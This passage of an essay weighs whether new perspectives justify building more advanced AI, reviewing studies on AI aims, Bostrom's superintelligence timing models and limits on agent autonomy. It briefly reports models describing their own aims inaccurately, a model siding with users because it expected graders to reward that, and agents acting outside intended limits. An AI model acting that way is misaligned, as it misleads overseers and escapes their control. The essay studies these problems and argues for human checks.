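The same difference could make the system's advice less reliable. Suppose half of all proposed projects are worth funding. An adviser who shares the group's aims recommends 90% of the good projects and 10% of the bad ones, so a recommended project has a 90% chance of being good. An equally knowledgeable adviser who benefits from running projects of any kind recommends 95% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones, so a recommended project has only a 61% chance of being good (0.95 / 1.55).

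However, a group can consider a question from an AI system without trusting the system. If the lunar system proposes a study of dust, people can decide whether the study is worth doing and check the results themselves. Unfamiliar aims are therefore safest where results are easy to check.

Whoever chooses the questions can still mislead a group without saying anything false. The factory manager could pay for careful studies of every other pollutant in the river, publish them honestly, and keep the town too busy to examine the solvent. An AI system that avoids unwelcome truths could have a similar effect if it chose the questions.

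Scientists deal with conflicts of interest partly by declaring them, but language models describe their own aims badly. When Yamin and colleagues asked models how serious they considered different errors, the answers matched only 24% to 58% of the models' decisions. Estimates inferred from the decisions themselves matched 61% to 82%. A group would therefore learn more about a system's aims by studying its decisions than by asking it. But a system may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that.

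### Assigning aims by instruction

People could instead tell AI systems which aims to adopt. One copy of a model could investigate the river for the resident and another for the manager, much as Singer and Garzino Demo propose giving models partly conflicting objectives. The group would get a wider range of questions without needing a system that has its own motives, and it could try this with the models it already uses.

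Models follow such instructions imperfectly. When Yamin and colleagues told models how much weight to give each kind of error, the models' decisions usually moved in the right direction, but often too far or not far enough, and sometimes they moved the wrong way. Mahajan and colleagues gave each model a ranking of 16 values based on its own earlier answers. This didn't reliably bring the models' choices closer to the ranking, and Claude models' choices moved further from it. Earlier work they cite had more success with three values than with six, so it may be easier to assign a single concern than a whole outlook. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found that models often contradict themselves when judging from a description of a person's preferences, though it notes that people are inconsistent too.

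Even a model that followed its instructions perfectly could adopt only aims that somebody had thought of. It would also lack the evidence people get from living in their own situation. If a study finds the river safe but the resident still has headaches, she has a reason to doubt the study. A model told to represent her doesn't have the headaches, and may stop once it has written its report.

The town could get much of what it is missing by involving the resident herself. She could choose the question and decide when the answer was good enough, while an AI system searched the literature and analysed the water samples. The group would gain her aim and her evidence, and the system wouldn't need aims of its own. This arrangement can't supply aims that no person has. Those would have to come from a system like the one on the Moon.

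## Whether new perspectives can justify building more advanced AI

Nobody can consult a system like the one on the Moon until someone builds it, and it might do harm as well as ask good questions. The case for building more advanced AI for the sake of new perspectives needs five premises:

1. People working together with the tools they have lack some insight that matters.
2. A more advanced AI system would supply it.
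3. People could recognise the insight and use it.
4. No safer route would supply it.
5. The gain outweighs the expected harm.

People may have other reasons to build these systems, such as profit, defence or faster cures. Those reasons could be good even if this argument fails.

### What people with tools are missing

People lack important insights, as gastroenterologists did when they blamed ulcers on stomach acid. King attributes some of these gaps to scientists learning from similar textbooks in similar institutions, which leads them to prefer similar theories, methods and kinds of explanation. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) adds that cautious funders tend to reward low-risk proposals that don't challenge accepted ideas.

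But a group can lack an insight that its own members could supply. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, says superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, which can do things no individual can. In a talk described in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he gave the example of Kaizen, a system Japan adopted after the Second World War. It gave factory workers carefully chosen information about the whole production process, and they became better at improving their own part of it.

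Weyl also stresses common knowledge, which is what everyone knows that everyone else knows. In "The Emperor's New Clothes", every onlooker sees that the emperor is naked, but they don't realise that the others see it too until a child laughs. If six people in a laboratory privately doubt a result, an anonymous poll may help them more than a new AI system would.

Weyl's examples show that people often make poor use of what they collectively know, but not that better organisation would always be enough. Mathematicians had universities, journals and prizes for 167 years without settling the Riemann hypothesis.

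### Whether a more advanced system would see things differently

King calls cognitive diversity "a key motivation" for investing in AI for science. An AI system has no reputation to protect and no career invested in a theory, and it can keep considering alternatives that people would drop. But he warns that AI doesn't automatically provide this diversity. A model trained on scientific papers also absorbs their fashions and omissions, and one that reproduced the literature perfectly might never start a scientific revolution.

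King therefore wants developers to design for diversity. They could combine systems with different training texts, architectures, starting assumptions and ways of representing knowledge, add critics that challenge the results, and run several independent searches. When the systems disagree, he would find out which assumptions divide them and choose an experiment to test those assumptions, rather than average the answers.

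A laboratory could do much of this with existing models. King's argument, like Singer and Garzino Demo's case for varied AI teams, supports *different* AI systems more directly than stronger ones.

In *A Philosophical Inquiry into AI-Inclusive Epistemology*, Younas and Zeng (2024) suggest that AI may develop epistemic perspectives of its own and become a "quasi-member of society", and that a theory of knowledge should therefore cover AI systems as well as people. This is a good reason not to assume that only people can have a perspective. But this possibility alone is a weak reason to build more advanced AI, which is expensive and risky, and experiments have so far found little sign that models pursue the same aims from one situation to the next.

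Perhaps the difference will come from large groups of AI agents. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) discuss how agents with roughly human abilities might together become superintelligent by dividing up work. Human organisations benefit from both parallel work and specialists. Today's AI groups often benefit only from parallel work, because many of their "specialists" are the same model with different prompts. Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question how far such a group can be more than the sum of its parts.

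Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence is also of limited use here. It requires a system to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with only the technology of 2010. They fixed the date because better tools keep making people more capable. Without a cutoff, people could in principle match any superintelligence by building one and asking it. The cutoff is sensible for a definition, but a laboratory deciding what to build in 2026 already has newer tools, and the definition doesn't measure what a more advanced system would add to them.

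*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) argues that fields such as cosmology have an enormous number of possible theories, most of which human intuition leaves unexamined. The paper's prototype, a group of cooperating agents called Denario, identified on its own the hidden symmetries that keep certain alternative theories of gravity free of physically impossible "ghosts".

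They use the biologist Stuart Kauffman's term *adjacent possible* for ideas already latent in existing knowledge. They think AI is superb at exploring these ideas, while people at their best create new conceptual frames. The quasi-Riemann proof, which combined known techniques, shows how valuable such ideas can be. A more advanced system would therefore probably supply some missing insights, most often connections between things people already know.

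### Whether people could use what it found

An insight helps only if people can tell it from the system's mistakes. Suppose a system finds a valid proof on 5% of its attempts. In 20 attempts, it has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one, which a group can identify with a proof checker. If the system instead gives advice that nobody can check, such as a proposed constitution, more attempts would only give the group more proposals to choose among.

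*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a philosophy thesis, compares choosing which AI "pseudoexperts" to rely on with choosing among human experts. A patient can ask how a surgeon's earlier operations turned out, but an adviser on one-off decisions has no comparable record.

Explanations can help, but a language model may give a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. King prefers a test that the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed in 1988. Michie called a system an *ultra-strong* learner if it could teach people what it had learned, so that they performed better than they could by studying the same data alone. Stephen Muggleton and colleagues ran such a test in 2018. People could not reliably work out a relational concept from examples, but they could apply it to new cases once they had a definition that a program had learned.

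Michie's test uses the right comparison, because it gives the people without the program the same data.

A result that people can check and use may still be dangerous, so confirming that it is right does not settle whether anyone should have it. For example, chemists could confirm in a laboratory that a new poison works. Jimenez and colleagues list this kind of misuse among the problems that institutions must solve before they deploy AI scientists responsibly.

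### Safer routes to the same insight

The argument is weakest where it assumes that no safer option would work, because people have barely tried some of the alternatives. For example, funders could support more unpopular ideas. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* suggests markets for scientific ideas that direct resources towards research outside the consensus. The proposal is for AI scientists, but a human funding agency could also set aside part of its budget for such research.

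People might also do better if they had more reason to try. Li and colleagues, who compared scientists' theories with those of language models, caution that some human participants may have made too little effort, which would have exaggerated the models' advantage. They recommend that future studies pay people for accurate predictions. That would cost very little compared with training a new model.

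Another option is to make existing AI models work less alike. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes Station, a shared environment where AI agents work on research problems. One prompt has an agent consider whether its work really differs from that of the others or just follows the leaderboard. The agent must then record in its private memory up to three technical assumptions that everyone relies on without questioning, and try to challenge at least one by experiment.

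Another Station prompt is based on the view that human researchers are often better at open problems, and asks how a human expert solved a similar problem. Arman found that such prompts may not work with every model, but a laboratory can test them on its own models in an afternoon.

Existing AI will also become much cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI task could fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. A university that can't afford ten thousand agents now could eventually run them, so human groups would become more capable even if nobody built a more advanced model. (So would people who want to misuse AI, which is one reason to call this route safer and not safe.)

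None of these routes is sure to produce the missing insight. The claim that only a more advanced system could supply it is most believable when many kinds of people have worked on a problem for years without success, despite good tools and strong incentives. Few problems meet that standard yet, because the best current tools are so new.

### What the system adds, and what it risks

Suppose a group has a 60% chance of solving a problem. More varied members and better tools would raise the chance to 64%, and also adding a more advanced AI system would raise it to 66%. The system then adds two percentage points to what the group could achieve without it. Comparing 66% with 60% would wrongly credit the system with the other four points too.

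If a solution is worth 100 units, the system adds 0.02 × 100 = 2 units. A 0.2% chance that it causes a loss of 1,000 units gives an expected loss of 0.002 × 1,000 = 2 units, which cancels the gain. The result changes greatly if people can't solve the problem without the system.

| Situation | Expected value without the system | Expected value with it | Gain | Chance of losing 1,000 that cancels the gain |
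|---|---|---|---|---|
| the system helps a little | 64 | 66 | 2 | 0.2% |
| only the system can solve the problem | 0 | 66 | 66 | 6.6% |
| only the system can solve it, but people recognise just half of its solutions | 0 | 33 | 33 | 3.3% |
| people would solve it anyway ten years later, when a solution is worth 80 | 80 | 93.2 | 13.2 | 1.3% |

In the last row, the system succeeds 66% of the time, and people solve the problem later if it fails (0.66 × 100 + 0.34 × 80 = 93.2). The system adds only 13.2 units, rather than 66, to the 80 that people would achieve without it, because its advantage is mainly speed.

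Supporters can fairly object that a system may work on many problems. If it adds 2 units of value to each of 50 problems, it adds 100 units. If the risk comes from building the system, regardless of how often it is used, it would take a 10% chance of losing 1,000 units to cancel that gain. But if each use carries its own risk, using the system more often increases both the risk and the gain.

A loss of 1,000 units is also only ten times the value of one solution, which is small for a catastrophe. If the possible loss were a million units, a chance of about one in 15,000 would cancel even the 66-unit gain from a problem that only the system could solve. Nobody can estimate such small chances well, so a large gain isn't enough to justify building the system when the possible harm is very great.

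### The cost of waiting

A decision not to build has costs too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligent system might find cures for disease and ageing. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the interests of people who are alive now, and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence reduced everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately would then increase their life expectancy if

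1,400 × (1 − chance that it kills everyone) > 40

which holds for any chance below 97%.

That figure comes from comparing an immediate launch with never launching. If people with existing tools could find treatments that gave everyone 700 years, the threshold would fall to 50%. If superintelligence increased people's remaining years only from 40 to 60, the threshold would be 33%. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments from other sources could justify a much longer wait, perhaps 50 years. He thinks death rates are unlikely to fall greatly soon, partly because clinical trials take time, but he doesn't estimate how likely such treatments are.

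In a later model, Bostrom lets safety research reduce the danger over time. Let p be the present chance of catastrophe, r the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The best time to wait is

(1/r) × ln(p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁))

or no time at all if this is negative. With his death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, a 20% danger that shrinks by a tenth each year justifies a wait of about eight months, while a 50% danger justifies about nine years.

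Most of the benefit in these models comes from better medicine, which a system might achieve by working faster than people, without seeing anything differently. Only the lives that safer routes would fail to save count toward the argument from new perspectives. If a system's unusual insight brought forward by one year a treatment that prevents 1% of all deaths, it would save about 620,000 people. But a one in 13,000 chance of killing everyone alive would result in as many deaths on average.

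The mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence. In *full speed ahead*, he calls such acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not imply any particular policy, and he leaves the interests of future generations to later work. Counting those interests would make extinction far worse and usually favour more caution.

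Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to less careful countries or into military programmes, or computing power might build up and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ended. These are strong reasons to design a pause carefully, but they don't make it more likely that a new system would offer an insight.

People could also take a middle course between launching superintelligence and giving up on its benefits. They could pursue ambitious goals in medicine and government with specialised AI, and with AI that helps them reason and coordinate, without building a general system that acts on its own. Better human judgement would then make later gambles on more advanced AI less dangerous. This may be too optimistic if harmful uses of AI spread faster than people learn to handle them, because people might then need a more advanced system to defend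 themselves.

### Research, deployment and autonomy

Developing a system, releasing it widely and letting it act without supervision are separate decisions. The prospect of new perspectives supports research most strongly, because researchers have to study a system to learn whether it offers any. Bostrom separates development from release with the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would move quickly until a system was ready, then consider a pause of months or a few years before full deployment, because safety researchers learn fastest once they have the system to study. Researchers could also use the pause to test whether the system finds anything that a varied group with current tools misses.

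Research carries its own risks, however. Jimenez and colleagues cite recent cases of AI agents acting outside their intended limits, and conclude that loosely worded instructions are not enough to keep agents safe. They recommend explicit limits on what an agent may do, records of its actions, and points at which a person must approve the next step.

The desire for new perspectives is also a reason to spread research funding more widely. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) objects to organising the field around artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI with broadly human abilities. Researchers disagree about what AGI means, and the paper argues that the term's vagueness hides disagreements about what AI is for. It calls for many specific goals, a more even division of computing power among different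 approaches, and more say for other disciplines and the people AI affects. It points out that AI researchers neglected deep learning, the basis of today's language models, for decades while industry invested in a different approach.

That history is a good warning against investing only in one kind of system. But general knowledge has helped find unexpected connections. The AI system that refuted Erdős's conjecture about distances between points used algebraic number theory, which a system trained only on geometry might never have tried. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues have a better case against making AGI the field's single goal than against building any general system.

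Wide deployment is harder to justify on the grounds that it adds new perspectives, because wide use can make those perspectives common. The first laboratory to consult an unusual system gets an unusual view, but once a thousand laboratories consult it, they all get the same view and may have stopped developing ideas of their own. Releasing the system could still be worthwhile for its accuracy or speed.

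Autonomy needs the most justification. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) describe five levels of AI autonomy. At the lowest, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use and when to stop. At the highest, it writes and runs new code beyond limits that people have set. They argue that the risks to people grow as the system gains control, and "find no clear benefit" in full autonomy.

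Since then, the benefits of letting agents write and run code have become much clearer. Genewein and colleagues mention a case in which AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. But an agent can do such work in a closed environment, while people decide what leaves it. King, who strongly favours automating science, agrees that autonomy isn't good in itself. When the risks are high, he thinks a supervised system may be better than an unrestricted one that produces the same science. He would let systems run routine experiments alone but require human approval for hazardous or irreversible ones.

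Mitchell and colleagues illustrate why the human check matters with a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews prepared for war, and people discovered the error only by comparing different warning systems. Removing these people would have removed a perspective that came from having other evidence to consult, not from being cleverer than the computers.

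The best argument for autonomy may be that it lets a system develop unfamiliar aims, which a system that only follows instructions has little chance to do. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that greater autonomy may help systems find solutions people would not foresee. But a system needs much less freedom to choose a question than to act on it. The system on the Moon could choose its own questions and still ask permission before drilling.
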